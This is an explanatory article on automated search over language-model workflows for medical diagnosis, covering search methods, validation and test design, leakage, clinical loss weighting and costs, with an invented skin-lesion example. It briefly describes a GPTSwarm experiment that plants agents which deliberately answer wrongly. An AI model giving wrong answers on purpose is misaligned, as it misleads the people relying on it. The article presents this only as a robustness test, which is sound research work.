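# Automatically designed language-model workflows for medical diagnosis: how they are built, tested and controlled

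## What an automatically designed diagnostic workflow is

An automatically designed diagnostic workflow is a program that turns a patient's data into a diagnosis in several steps, which another program has chosen and connected. Most of the steps are calls to a large language model, a neural network that produces text in response to text and often images. The rest are calls to tools, such as a search of the medical literature or a classifier for X-rays. Engineers have laid out the steps themselves for most multi-step medical systems. Workflow search automates this work. A search program changes the layout, runs the new version on cases with a known diagnosis, and keeps the change if the score improves.

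### A small example

Take an invented case. A clinic has a photograph of a brown patch on a patient's forearm, and a developer wants a program that returns a ranked list of likely diagnoses. The program could have three steps:

- a describing step, in which a language model that accepts images writes down the colour, border, surface and size of the patch, under an instruction not to name a disease;
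- an image-search step, which takes the same photograph and returns the five most similar pictures from a labelled collection, with their diagnoses;
- a deciding step, in which a language model receives the description and the five labels and writes three diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a confidence between 0 and 1.

If the highest confidence is below 0.7, the workflow returns the case to the describing step with a question about what is still unclear. It can do this at most twice.

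Each step is a node. An edge carries one node's output to another, and the return path is an edge that the program follows only under a certain condition. The nodes and edges form a graph, and a workflow is a graph that takes in a patient's data and outputs a diagnosis. The language model that answers the calls is the backbone model. The describing and deciding nodes can share one backbone model and do different work because each has its own prompt, the instruction that the program sends with the case. Many papers call a node with a role and a prompt an "agent". The image search is a tool, meaning ordinary software that takes an input and returns a result.

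Suppose the first description reads "brown patch, 8 mm, rough surface", and the image search returns two melanomas and three seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless growths. The deciding node ranks keratosis first at 0.55. This is below the threshold, so the describing node runs again with a question about the border. The new description mentions a notched edge and two shades of brown, and the deciding node now ranks melanoma first at 0.75. The trace of this case is the record of what each node received and produced. Without it, a developer would see only the final list and couldn't tell that the loop had changed the answer. *RadAgents* (2025) describes a hand-built system for reading chest X-rays that logs every step and intermediate output of each run.

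Real graphs are somewhat larger. *MDIA* (2026) describes a hand-built one with seven nodes, which the company Tiet AI runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. An intake node with 14 medical tools gathers material into a dossier, a router node uses the dossier to pick a specialty, the matching expert node works on the case, and an output node puts the answer together. The router chooses again for each patient, but the nodes and possible routes are fixed by the engineers. They are also fixed in the hand-designed graph in *Beyond the Individual* (2026), where an orchestrator node selects which specialist nodes to call as a consultation unfolds. Workflow search differs from this kind of routing because it happens before the workflow runs and produces the graph in which any routing takes place. The distinction is not always clear, since *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent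 Systems* (2026) lists general-purpose systems, including MaAS, that decide on a graph separately for each query.

Researchers also represent workflows differently, which affects what a search can find. In *MedDCR*, Zheng, Nassar and colleagues (2025) define a workflow as $W = (G, \phi)$, where $G$ is the graph and $\phi$ holds the settings of its nodes. They require $G$ to be acyclic, so that no path leads from a node back to itself. The skin example breaks this rule because it contains a loop. A developer could replace the loop with two extra copies of the describing and deciding nodes that run only if confidence stays low. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) instead represents a workflow as a Python program, with one file for the graph and one for the prompts, and such a program can contain the loop directly.

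### Which cases serve which purpose

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 labelled photographs. Components of the system learn from the training set before the search starts; here, that set is the 600 photographs that fill the image-search collection. Another 200 form the validation set. During the search, each candidate workflow runs on these cases, and the search program uses the scores to choose between candidates. The last 200 form the test set, which is kept out of the search. The developer runs only the chosen workflow on it, to estimate how well the workflow would do on new patients. *Fusion is the New Mutation* (2026), which concerns workflow search outside medicine, follows this pattern and averages three runs of the final workflow on the test set to reduce the effect of chance.

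A separate test set is needed because a workflow that scores highest among fifty candidates on 200 cases does so partly because it happens to suit those cases. Li, Hao and Liu (2026) give a sense of the size of this effect in *Inference-Time Agentic Decision Rules Beat Longer Evolving Search for Multi-Image Medical Reasoning*. They had a program rewrite the prompts for multiple-choice questions about sequences of medical images, but kept the decision structure they had written themselves. They used 1,331 of the 2,851 questions for the search, 665 to choose among its results and 855 for the final test. Their best strategy using a Qwen3.5 model averaged 62.50% on the 665 questions and 57.89% on the 855.

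Both figures are top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the first answer is correct. Top-k accuracy is looser and counts a case as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in the first k answers. If the patch is a melanoma and the answers are keratosis, melanoma and wart, in that order, the case counts as wrong for top-1 and right for top-3.

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the system before or during the test. Suppose the clinic photographed the same patch twice, and one picture is in the image-search collection while the other is in the test set. The image search will return the first picture with its diagnosis, and the test score will overstate how well the workflow does on patients it has not seen. Li and his co-workers guarded against a similar problem by keeping all questions from one source video in the same set. Leakage can also come through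 the backbone model, if its makers trained it on web pages that contain the test questions. So Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, screened their questions for signs that models had memorised them.

### Four things that can change

Four parts of the skin system are open to change:

- the graph, for instance by adding a second describing node or removing the image search;
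- the prompts, for instance by asking the describing node for the symmetry of the patch as well;
- the stored memory, if the system saves a note on each confirmed case and retrieves it for similar ones later;
- the model weights, the numbers inside the backbone model, which further training on skin photographs would adjust.

Workflow search covers both the graph and the prompts. The two usually change together, because a new model-calling node does nothing until it has a prompt. Some writers separate them, however. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that write software, uses "workflow evolution" only for changes to the arrangement of stages and their dependencies. Under that definition, the search over prompts for image sequences would not count as workflow evolution.

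The label "self-evolving" is much looser, and medical papers apply it to a system whichever of the four parts changes. *SkinGPT-X* (2026), which deals with skin disease, uses the label in its title, but the arrangement of its agents stays fixed while the system builds up a store of confirmed cases and guidelines distilled from them. The "self-evolving" system in *EMR* (2026) likewise adds to a library of experience and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In *EGSE*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) classify systems that accumulate memories, tools, plans or skills as self-evolving. Their own system refines a library of "workflows", but each of these is a written list of checks added to the model's prompt, and the graph stays the same. The label can also cover changes to the model's weights. The system in *Evolving Medical Imaging Agents via Experience-driven Self-skill Discovery* (2026) turns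 tool sequences that have worked before into new composite tools, and according to Li and colleagues, its developers also train the model to call them.

The word "graph" can refer to medical knowledge rather than a workflow. In *MedEinst* (2026), "graph and memory evolution" refers to graphs that link diseases to their typical and distinguishing findings.

The usage is understandable because all these systems are supposed to become more accurate with experience. But the differences between them are large for anyone who has to test one. A graph found by search stays the same until someone runs the search again, whereas a memory that grows with every confirmed case can change the system from one day to the next.

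### Where the idea came from

Searching over structure is older than language models. In neural architecture search, a program proposes arrangements of a neural network's layers, trains each candidate, and keeps those that score best on validation data. Workflow search does the same with arrangements of whole model calls, but it can usually run each candidate without training it because the backbone model is already trained.

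Medical systems with several model calls started from a different idea, which was to imitate a hospital team. In *Tree-of-Reasoning* (2025), for example, one agent plays an outpatient doctor and others play laboratory, radiology and pathology doctors. The agents work in a predefined order, each on its own kind of data, and a discussion follows if their conclusions conflict. Other hand-built designs fix less in advance. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes two of them. MedAgents assigns expert roles to suit the case and then goes through rounds of synthesis and review. MDAgents leaves basic questions to a single agent and convenes a team for advanced ones. In each of these systems, people wrote the rules for forming the team.

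Outside medicine, developers also began with fixed teams. As *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* recounts, later work such as GPTSwarm and DyLAN treated agents as nodes and their communication channels as edges, and set about optimising the graph. AFlow, a widely used search method, states the problem in a form that *A²Flow* (2025) summarises: find the workflow that maximises an evaluation function on a given task. In symbols,

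$$W^* = \arg\max_{W \in S} F(W),$$

where $S$ is the search space, the set of workflows that the permitted changes can reach, and $F$ is the objective, the number that the search tries to raise. If the permitted changes let the program add, remove and reword nodes in the skin workflow but not swap the backbone model, then no workflow with another backbone is in $S$, however good it might be. In *MedDCR* the objective is the average score on the validation set, minus a penalty for breaking the official coding rules and another for cost. A framework for skin disease brought the same approach to diagnosis, with changes to single nodes, to the structure that connects them and to the framework as a whole.

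### What a search could gain, and what its score leaves out

Designing a workflow automatically takes engineers less work. Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers who fix a layout by hand may also miss good ones in medical coding, which means assigning standard billing and record-keeping codes to clinical notes. In their example, a search might find a step that human designers might not think of, which compares nearly identical codes and removes the duplicates.

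Another hope is that the search will fit the structure to the task. *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) gives this some support. It compared hand-chosen graphs and found that the best one depended on the kind of disease. A hierarchical arrangement was the most accurate overall, at 50.0%, but a collaborative one was particularly strong in respiratory and urogenital disease. An adversarial arrangement, in which agents had to criticise one another's conclusions, was most harmful in the easier categories, where debate complicated otherwise clear cases. However, the control arrangement was nearly as accurate as the hierarchical one, so choosing the right graph may bring only a modest benefit.

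The difficulty is choosing an objective for the search, which needs a number that a computer can calculate thousands of times and that stands in for benefit to patients. Top-1 accuracy on the skin photographs counts every error equally. If a changed workflow gets three more warts right and two more melanomas wrong, it scores one case higher and the search program will keep it. Accuracy also doesn't measure how the workflow reached an answer. Li and colleagues point out that a correct final answer can hide flawed reasoning or a misused tool.

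The test cases may also represent clinical work poorly. *AgentClinic* turned exam problems that give all the facts at once into simulated consultations, in which the model has to gather the facts step by step. Accuracy could drop to below a tenth of its original value. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists other constraints that accuracy on fixed cases doesn't measure, such as limits on time and cost, differences between hospitals and scanners, and the need to audit every action. A developer can add some of these to the objective as penalties, but usually has no label from which to compute benefit to the patient.

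### How much direct evidence exists

In at least three published studies, a program searched over whole graphs for a medical task. Of these, only the skin-disease study was about diagnosing patients from their images.

*MedDCR* describes a searched workflow that assigns codes to clinical notes. On a set of notes called MDACE, the workflow reached an F1 score of 0.47 with GPT-4o and 0.51 with GPT-5. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned codes that are right with the share of right codes that the system finds.) An older language model trained specifically for the task reached 0.48. The workflow therefore beat the older model with GPT-5 but not with GPT-4o, and its lead of 0.03 was smaller than the 0.04 gained by switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

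Shao and colleagues ran AFlow on 862 difficult medical questions, mostly exam-style. With GPT-4o, the workflow AFlow found answered an average of 29.8% correctly, compared with 26.2% for a single prompt asking the model to reason step by step. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the workflow scored 20.1% and the single prompt 19.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Newer models have since replaced both.

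There is plenty of related work. *DoctorAgents* (2026), for example, uses language-model agents to improve a conventional machine-learning pipeline for clinical data, so it searches for a better pipeline rather than a better graph of model calls. In a survey of medical agents with more than 300 references, Zhu and colleagues describe clinical self-evolution as an aspiration that nobody has yet realised. For most practical questions about searched diagnostic workflows, the evidence therefore has to come from hand-built medical systems or from searches on tasks such as mathematics and programming, and it is uncertain how well that evidence transfers.

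## Setting up the search: permitted changes, score and procedure

Before a workflow search can start, a developer has to decide which changes the search program may make, how it picks the next candidate, and what score it tries to raise. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, call these the search space, the search algorithm and the evaluation function. The main search methods come from outside medicine, but the search space and algorithm carry over to diagnosis fairly easily. The evaluation function needs more work, because most benchmarks count every wrong answer equally, while a clinic has to treat some errors as worse than others.

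### Which changes to permit

Most searches build candidate workflows from a few operations. The table shows six of them applied to the skin workflow, which describes a patch, looks up similar pictures and then ranks diagnoses.

| Operation | Example in the skin workflow | Effect on calls and time |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Add a second describing node, or delete one | One call more or fewer per case |
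| Prompt | Ask the describing node for the symmetry of the patch | No extra calls |
| Tool | Replace the image search with a trained classifier | Depends on the tool |
| Branch | Send patches under a nail to their own deciding node | Extra calls only for those cases |
| Loop | Return low-confidence cases to the describing node | Varies by case, so it needs a limit |
| Parallel | Run three deciding nodes at once and take a vote | Three times the deciding calls, little extra delay |

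*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 77 works, includes the permitted edits in its definition of a workflow template, along with the nodes, edges, node settings and scheduling rule. Developers would do well to write down the permitted edits too, because two searches that start from the same graph can reach very different workflows if one can only reword prompts and the other can add branches.

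The notation also limits which workflows the search can find. Acyclic graphs rule out loops and need complicated extensions to express conditions, so *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) represents the whole workflow as code.

If the list of operations is too short, the search can't make the repair that the workflow needs. For example, if the skin workflow misses melanomas because no node fetches the patient's older photographs, rewording the prompts won't help. *Maestro* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2025) gives some idea of how much changes to structure can add. Its optimiser, developed at the company RELAI.ai, beat three prompt optimisers by an average of 12%, 4.9% and 4.86% on two benchmarks when it could change both graph and prompts. When it could change only prompts, it led by 9.65%, 2.37% and 2.41%. Changing the graph therefore added about 2.5 points to each lead, and better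 prompts accounted for the rest.

*Multi-Agent Design* (2025) found less benefit from structure. In its comparison with GPTSwarm, graph optimisation mostly removed connections from a fully connected graph, which reduced the compute needed to run it, while prompt optimisation improved accuracy more. Neither result concerns diagnosis, but a search over prompts alone is easy to set up, and a developer could run one first to see how much improvement is left for structural changes to make.

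The opposite mistake is to permit almost everything. Hu and colleagues argue for searching over code because a programming language can express any workflow and language models write code well. But a search usually tries only 20 to 60 candidates, a tiny fraction of the possible workflows. When the AFlow team ran Hu and colleagues' method with GPT-4o-mini as the backbone model, the resulting workflows averaged 67.2 across six benchmarks, while a single direct call averaged 72.8. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MaAS, reports the same ordering on five benchmarks, with 75.1 for the searched workflows and 77.5 for the direct call. Both teams were promoting rival methods, which may have biased their tests, so the second result isn't fully independent confirmation.

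AFlow also uses code but searches a narrower space. It fixes the backbone model, the output format and the temperature (a setting for how random the model's output is), and lets the search change prompts and connections. It also supplies operators, ready-made groups of nodes such as "review and revise" or "produce several answers and combine them". Operators seem to save time more than they raise the final score. On school maths problems, AFlow reached 93.1% without them and 93.5% in its main results. For skin disease, a developer might supply an operator that compares two lookalike diagnoses. *A²Flow* proposes operators that adapt to the task, so nobody has to write the list by hand.

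A search that fixes the backbone model can produce a workflow that is good for that model but mediocre for another. On programming problems run with GPT-4o-mini, the workflow that AFlow found using the same model scored 94.7%, while one found using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8%. A clinic that switches models should therefore expect to repeat the search, or at least the tests.

Some changes should be off limits whatever the search method. Hu and colleagues ran all generated code in isolated containers and inspected it by hand, because code written by a model can be accidentally destructive. When the workflow handles patient data, a new node could also send a record to an outside service. A list of approved tools and a fixed limit on loops are simple precautions.

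### How the program picks the next candidate

The simplest procedure repeats one cycle, which *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls "sample-evaluate-iterate". Hu and colleagues' version is Meta Agent Search, though most later papers refer to it as ADAS, after the title of the paper. It works as follows:

1. The archive starts with known designs, such as a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and their scores.
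2. A language model called the meta agent reads the archive, describes a new design in words and writes it as a Python function. It then reviews its own proposal twice to check that the idea is new.
3. The function runs on the validation set. If it crashes, the meta agent gets up to five attempts at a repair.
4. The design and its score go into the archive, and the cycle starts again.

The archive keeps weak designs because later ones can reuse their parts. On ARC, a set of grid puzzles, the best design combined feedback ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12, none of which had immediately produced a high score. That search ran for 25 iterations on only 20 validation puzzles, with GPT-4 as the meta agent and GPT-3.5 as the backbone model. Its best design solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, while the best hand-made one solved 8.0%. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are of historical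 interest.

In the same experiments, the searched designs gained a lot in reading comprehension and maths but little on graduate-level science questions. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 didn't know enough science, and no arrangement of calls can supply missing knowledge. Likewise, if a backbone model has never learned what a rare skin tumour looks like, the permitted changes have to include a tool that supplies that knowledge.

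#### AFlow: a tree of workflows

AFlow arranges candidate workflows in a tree, where each branch is one change to the parent workflow. It uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which runs most of its trials on branches that have scored well but keeps sampling the others. In each round, the program selects a parent workflow and gives a language model logs of its predictions and a record of earlier changes to it, including failed ones. The model then proposes one change. The program runs the new workflow five times on the validation set and adds its mean score to the parent's record.

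The program selects the parent at random, with probability

$$P(i) = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\exp\big(\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})\big)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of candidate workflows (the best few plus the initial one), $s_i$ is the score of workflow $i$, and $s_{\max}$ is the highest score. The first term guarantees every workflow a minimum chance of being selected, and the second raises that chance for workflows with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2 and $\alpha$ to 0.4.

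Suppose four workflows score 80, 78, 75 and 60 points. The rule selects them with probabilities of about 55%, 28%, 12% and 5%. If the same scores are expressed as fractions (0.80 instead of 80), the exponentials become almost equal and each workflow has a 24% to 26% chance of selection, so the search hardly favours the better ones. Anyone who replaces accuracy with a clinical loss therefore has to adjust $\alpha$ to the new scale.

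To save money, AFlow first runs a blank workflow five times and keeps only the validation problems on which the score varies most. With skin photographs, this step would change the share of melanomas in the validation set. It could also discard the melanomas that the blank workflow misses every time, which are the cases where a better workflow would help most.

In 2024, 20 rounds of AFlow produced workflows that averaged 80.3 across six benchmarks, compared with 76.0 for the best hand-designed method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed the changes and GPT-4o-mini answered the workflows' calls. More recent tree searches follow the same basic procedure but use more of the available information. *FlowScout* (2026) stores a mean reward for each workflow, $Q = W/C$, where $W$ is the total reward passed back to it and $C$ is the number of visits. It also matches changes to types of failure. After a mismatched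 tool call, it may add or revise a tool node, and after invalid tool inputs, it may give a new prompt to the node that writes them. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), one model proposes a workflow and a second criticises and improves it. The tree records cost and failed cases along with the score.

#### GPTSwarm: a probability for each edge

Zhuge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GPTSwarm*, search mainly over the connections between nodes. With $d$ possible edges there are $2^d$ combinations, so 20 edges already give more than a million. Instead of testing them one by one, the program gives each edge $i$ a probability $\theta_i$. It then draws a graph by including each edge with that probability and skips any edge that would close a cycle. After scoring $M$ such graphs, it updates the probabilities:

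$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} u(G_j)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(G_j).$$

In this rule, $u(G_j)$ is the score of graph $G_j$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The gradient is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes $G_j$ more likely, so a graph with a high score moves $\theta$ further in its direction than a graph with a low one. Suppose one possible edge passes the labels from the image search to the describing node, and the descriptions get worse because they drift towards those labels. Graphs without this edge will score higher on average, and the edge's probability will fall over many updates.

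Zhuge and colleagues tested this by mixing agents that deliberately answered wrongly with honest ones. After 200 updates, each using four sampled graphs, the group's score had recovered to that of a single honest agent but no higher. A group of seven agents with different roles beat the single agent by 2.1 points (±1.1). All agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo. GPTSwarm uses a separate routine to rewrite prompts, one node at a time. *Generalizing Test-time Compute-optimal Scaling as an Optimizable Graph* (2025) extends the use of probabilities beyond edges to each node's role and backbone model, under a fixed computing budget.

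#### MaAS: a different graph for each query

ADAS, AFlow and GPTSwarm normally find one workflow for a whole task. MaAS instead learns a probability distribution over graphs and draws a new graph for each query. Its building blocks are operators such as a single prompt, a debate or a loop that calls tools, arranged in up to four layers. A small controller network scores the operators for each query. In each layer, it adds operators from the highest score down until their combined score passes 0.3. One operator is an exit, which ends the graph early. MaAS might therefore use one model call for an ordinary mole and a debate for an ambiguous patch of skin.

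During training, the program draws $K$ graphs for a query, runs them and gives each a weight:

$$m_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_i p_i} - \lambda\,\frac{c_k}{\sum_i c_i},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that graph $k$ gives the right answer, and $c_k$ is its cost in tokens, the pieces of text by which model providers charge. The update makes graphs with a high weight more likely. In Zhang and colleagues' tests $\lambda$ was at most 0.01. A graph that used up all the tokens of its group would lose only 0.01, so cost mainly decides between graphs that answer about equally well. That was enough to matter. When the team removed the cost term, accuracy barely changed, but the cost per query rose by 37% on programming problems and by 49% on maths. A language model also rewrites the prompts and the operators themselves after reading what went wrong, and accuracy fell most when the team switched this part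 off.

MaAS averaged 83.6 on five benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini and AFlow averaged 82.3, so the main advantage of MaAS is its lower cost. Yue and colleagues distinguish the reusable template from the realised graph, which is the structure that runs on one input. In a MaAS-style system the realised graph can differ from patient to patient, and some graphs may never have run on a test case, which is a drawback for diagnosis. A hospital would have to store the realised graph with every trace. *FlowBank* (2026) suggests a compromise in which the developer prepares a set of workflows in advance and the system reuses them according to the query, so a hospital could test each workflow beforehand.

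#### AgentSwift: predicting scores before paying for them

*AgentSwift* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches a larger space with fewer full evaluations. A candidate consists of a workflow plus modules for memory, tool use and planning. Before the search, the team scored 220 candidates and used them to train a language model with 7 billion parameters to predict the score of a new one. Each round has three steps. Recombination swaps one part for another from a library, mutation writes a new part, and refinement adjusts a part in response to failed cases. Each step produces several variants and passes on the one with the best predicted score. Only the variant chosen in the third step is run on the real task.

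The selection rule resembles AFlow's but adds a bonus for surprise, defined as the prediction error $u = |s - \hat{s}|$, where $\hat{s}$ is a candidate's predicted score and $s$ is its real score. The exponent in the rule becomes $\alpha\big((1-\beta)s_i + \beta u_i - s_{\max}\big)$, where $s_{\max}$ is now the highest combined value of score and surprise. With $\beta$ set to 0.4, the search returns to candidates that the predictor misjudged as well as to those that scored well.

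In the AgentSwift comparison, each search method could evaluate 60 candidates, with GPT-4o-mini as the backbone model. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, AgentSwift's best design succeeded in 80.6% of cases, compared with 70.1% for the best design from any other search method. The margin on maths was smaller, 62.8% against 59.7%. None of the seven benchmarks is medical. A predictor for diagnostic workflows would need its own scored examples, but perhaps not many. On a benchmark that AgentSwift's predictor hadn't seen, about 30 examples brought it close to its accuracy with the full data.

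A tree search over a short list of changes is probably the easiest method to defend for a first diagnostic search, because it ends with one graph and the tree shows how each change affected the score.

### What the score should count

Each of these procedures works with whatever number the developer supplies. Hu and colleagues used performance alone and left cost and delay to future work. MaAS subtracts $\lambda$ times the token cost from performance. The same form can hold the quantities that matter in a clinic:

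$$J(W) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(W(x), y) + \lambda_1\,\text{tokens} + \lambda_2\,\text{delay} + \lambda_3\,\text{tests ordered}\,\big].$$

Here $x$ is the patient's data, $y$ is the true diagnosis, and $L$ is the diagnostic loss, a table that assigns a penalty to each kind of error. The expectation is an average over patients. The output $W(x)$ is either a diagnosis or the answer "refer", which has its own penalty, $r$. Since a lower $J$ is better, the search maximizes the objective $F(W) = -J(W)$.

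The loss table can reverse the choice between two workflows. Take 1,000 lesions, of which 50 are melanomas. Workflow A makes 100 errors, and 20 of them are missed melanomas. Workflow B makes 110 errors, and 5 of them are missed melanomas. Accuracy selects A, with 90% against 89%. Now let a missed melanoma cost 20 and any other error 1:

$$J_A = 20 \times 20 + 80 \times 1 = 480, \qquad J_B = 5 \times 20 + 105 \times 1 = 205.$$

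These are totals over the 1,000 lesions, and they select B.

The figure of 20 is debatable, but B is still better at much lower values. If a missed melanoma counts as $c$ other errors, the totals are $20c + 80$ for A and $5c + 105$ for B, so B is better whenever $c$ is above about 1.67. Accuracy can mislead even more if the only question is whether a lesion is a melanoma, because a workflow that always answered "no" would make just 50 errors, fewer than A or B.

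#### When to refer

Referral needs a penalty, $r$, as well. If $r$ is zero, the best workflow refers everybody. Suppose $r$ is 0.5 and the workflow gives a lesion a probability $p$ of being a melanoma. The expected loss is $20p$ for calling it harmless and $1-p$ for calling it a melanoma. Provided its probabilities are reliable, the workflow should therefore call the lesion harmless if $p$ is below 2.5%, call it a melanoma if $p$ is above 50%, and refer the patient if $p$ is in between.

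Suppose B now refers 100 lesions, including 3 of its 5 missed melanomas and 40 of its other errors. Its loss falls from 205 to $2 \times 20 + 65 + 100 \times 0.5 = 155$. These referrals would earn no credit under an objective that counts only correct answers. Such an objective can also reward a workflow for answering requests that the backbone model alone would refuse.

#### Setting the other weights

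The weights have to express tokens, delay and tests in the same unit as errors. Suppose the clinic values an ordinary error at \$50 and each lesion takes four model calls at one cent each. The calls for 1,000 lesions then cost \$40, or 0.8 of an error, which hardly affects the choice. Tests matter much more, since a biopsy that costs \$100 counts as two ordinary errors. If B found its 15 extra melanomas by ordering 140 more biopsies than A, its loss would rise by 280 to 485, and the search would select A again. A dermatologist may well think that finding one more melanoma justifies nine biopsies, in which case the weight of 20 for a miss was too low. Clinicians should debate the weights before the search, because the program will apply them thousands of times without further review.

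Past records make the test term harder to use. Zhu and colleagues describe a medical agent as one that observes only incomplete evidence of the patient's condition. Ordering a test adds to that evidence, but if a candidate workflow orders a biopsy that the patient never had, the record contains no result to return. The developer can restrict the search to tests that every validation patient received, or simulate the missing results and accept the resulting error.

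A hard limit on delay may be simpler than a weight. A clinic that needs an answer while the patient is in the room can reject any candidate workflow that takes longer than a minute.

The loss is also harder to estimate reliably from a validation set than accuracy is. With melanomas at 5%, a set of 200 photographs contains 10, and a single miss changes the average loss by 0.1. The gap between A and B is 0.275 per lesion, so three misses could change which one scores better. Picking the best of many candidates adds further chance gains. Including more melanomas and reweighting the cases afterwards helps. If 40 of the 200 are melanomas, each should count as a quarter of a case, and each of the other lesions as about 1.19, to restore the clinic's proportions.

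### What a search costs

The number of model calls in a search is roughly

$$\text{candidates} \times \text{validation cases} \times \text{runs per case} \times \text{calls per run}.$$

The skin search tests 20 candidates on 200 photographs, with five runs per photograph, as in AFlow, and four calls per run, for a total of 80,000 calls. At one cent per call, that costs \$800. The calls that propose new candidates add little, since there are only a few per round. Running each case once would cut the cost to \$160, but the scores would be noisier.

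Published searches have been cheaper because they mostly used small models on short text problems. The MaAS team measured three searches on the same maths benchmark with GPT-4o-mini. AFlow cost \$22.50 and took 184 minutes, GPTSwarm cost \$7.02 and took 129 minutes, and MaAS cost \$3.38 and took 53 minutes. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports about \$44 for one AFlow search with 20 rounds and five validation runs. Searches on tasks with many steps cost far more. Li and colleagues cite a cost of \$60 to evaluate one simple agent on ALFWorld, so evaluating 60 candidates at that price would cost \$3,600. A search for a diagnostic workflow that reads long records or many images could cost any amount in this range or more.

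The procedures also distribute their calls differently. In the GPTSwarm experiment with planted agents, each sampled graph answered one question, so 200 updates with four graphs took 800 runs. AFlow's pattern on the skin photographs would take 20,000 runs. But one question gives little information about a graph, so GPTSwarm has to average out the noise over many updates. If only one case in twenty is a melanoma, most updates would contain no information about missed melanomas.

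Another way to save money is to avoid most of the search. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) builds a workflow from structural patterns distilled beforehand. Designing one cost less than a cent per benchmark and under 0.6% of total spending on its four main benchmarks. Almost all the money went on running the finished workflow, which made between two and seven calls per problem. In a clinic, too, running the skin workflow at four one-cent calls per photograph would cost more than its \$800 search after 20,000 patients. Reusing patterns requires good ones, however, and few searches in diagnosis exist to supply them.

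Screening candidates on a small batch and then running only the promising ones on the full validation set works better for accuracy than for the melanoma loss. A batch of 50 photographs in the clinic's usual proportions contains two or three melanomas, too few to reject a candidate for missing one.

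## A worked case: evolving a workflow for skin disease

The invented skin workflow closely resembles a published one. In *Learning to Be A Doctor*, Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started with a single call to a language model and used a search program to build it into a workflow, guided by the cases the workflow got wrong. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the final workflow ranked the correct disease first for 29.28% of the test photographs in one collection and 90.83% in an easier one, compared with 20.27% and 50.83% when GPT-4o answered directly.

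These gains may be due, at least in part, to a tool rather than to a better graph. The search gave the workflow a tool that looks up similar photographs together with their diagnoses, and the methods in the comparison, as the paper describes them, had no such tool. In the easier collection, some of the photographs that the tool returns may be altered copies of the test photographs.

### The photographs

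Each case consists of a photograph and the name of a disease. The workflow gets no medical history and can't examine the patient, so the task is image classification, a much narrower job than the title suggests.

The harder collection is SkinCon, in which dermatologists have marked each photograph for 48 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" or "ulcer". GPT-4o's first five answers include the right disease for only 36.04% of the SkinCon test photographs. The easier collection, Augmented Skin Conditions, covers six diseases. "Augmented" means that it includes altered copies of the original photographs, typically rotated, flipped, cropped or recoloured. Developers often add such copies when they have too few photographs to train a classifier.

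The team took 50 training images and 50 validation images from each collection. *Learning to Be A Doctor* reports test sets of 224 images for SkinCon and 120 for the six-class set. In training, the search program studies errors made on the training images, without adjusting any model's weights. With only 50 validation images, one more correct answer raises the score by two points, so a useless change can easily look like an improvement.

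### One iteration

The program can change single nodes, their connections or the whole framework, and each iteration of the search goes through the same steps:

1. The current workflow runs on the training cases.
2. A language model examines each wrong answer and classes the error as one of image reading or one of decision.
3. The program writes out the current graph in Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams.
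4. Using the errors and the diagram, the language model proposes changes to the structure and the prompts.
5. The program filters the proposals and checks the ones that remain.
6. It applies the changes and runs the new workflow on the validation images.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the workflow has one node that describes a photograph and another that decides on the diagnosis, and that it mistakes psoriasis for eczema. If the description mentions a thick, silvery scale with a sharp edge, which is typical of psoriasis, the error lies in the decision. If the description mentions only faint redness with a blurred edge, the error lies in the reading of the image. A better prompt for the describing node might fix the misreading, while the wrong decision might call for a node that compares lookalike diseases, or for some reference photographs.

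In Mermaid, the workflow of this example takes three lines:

```
graph LR
  Photo --> Describe
  Describe --> Decide
```

If the language model proposes an image search that runs alongside the description, the new graph takes five:

```
graph LR
  Photo --> Describe
  Photo --> ImageSearch
  Describe --> Decide
  ImageSearch --> Decide
```

Language models have seen a lot of this kind of notation, and a few lines of it contain the whole structure. The check in the fifth step is useful because a proposed edge may lead to a node that doesn't exist, or a new node may produce output that no other node uses.

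This procedure gives the model much more information than Meta Agent Search, in which the meta agent works mainly from earlier designs and their scores. A score of 30% shows only that 35 of 50 answers were wrong. If 25 of those were image-reading errors, it makes sense to work on the describing node first.

The classification of errors is also the hardest part of the procedure to trust. The six-class labels give the disease in each photograph but not what is visible, so a language model has to judge whether the description was right. If it misread the photograph the first time, it may well misread it again, and would then attribute the error to the deciding node when it began with the description. SkinCon can be used to measure how often this happens, because the dermatologists' 48 concepts record what a specialist saw in each photograph. If a specialist marked a plaque and the describing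 node didn't mention one, the error probably came from reading the image, whatever the language model concluded.

### From one node to a graph

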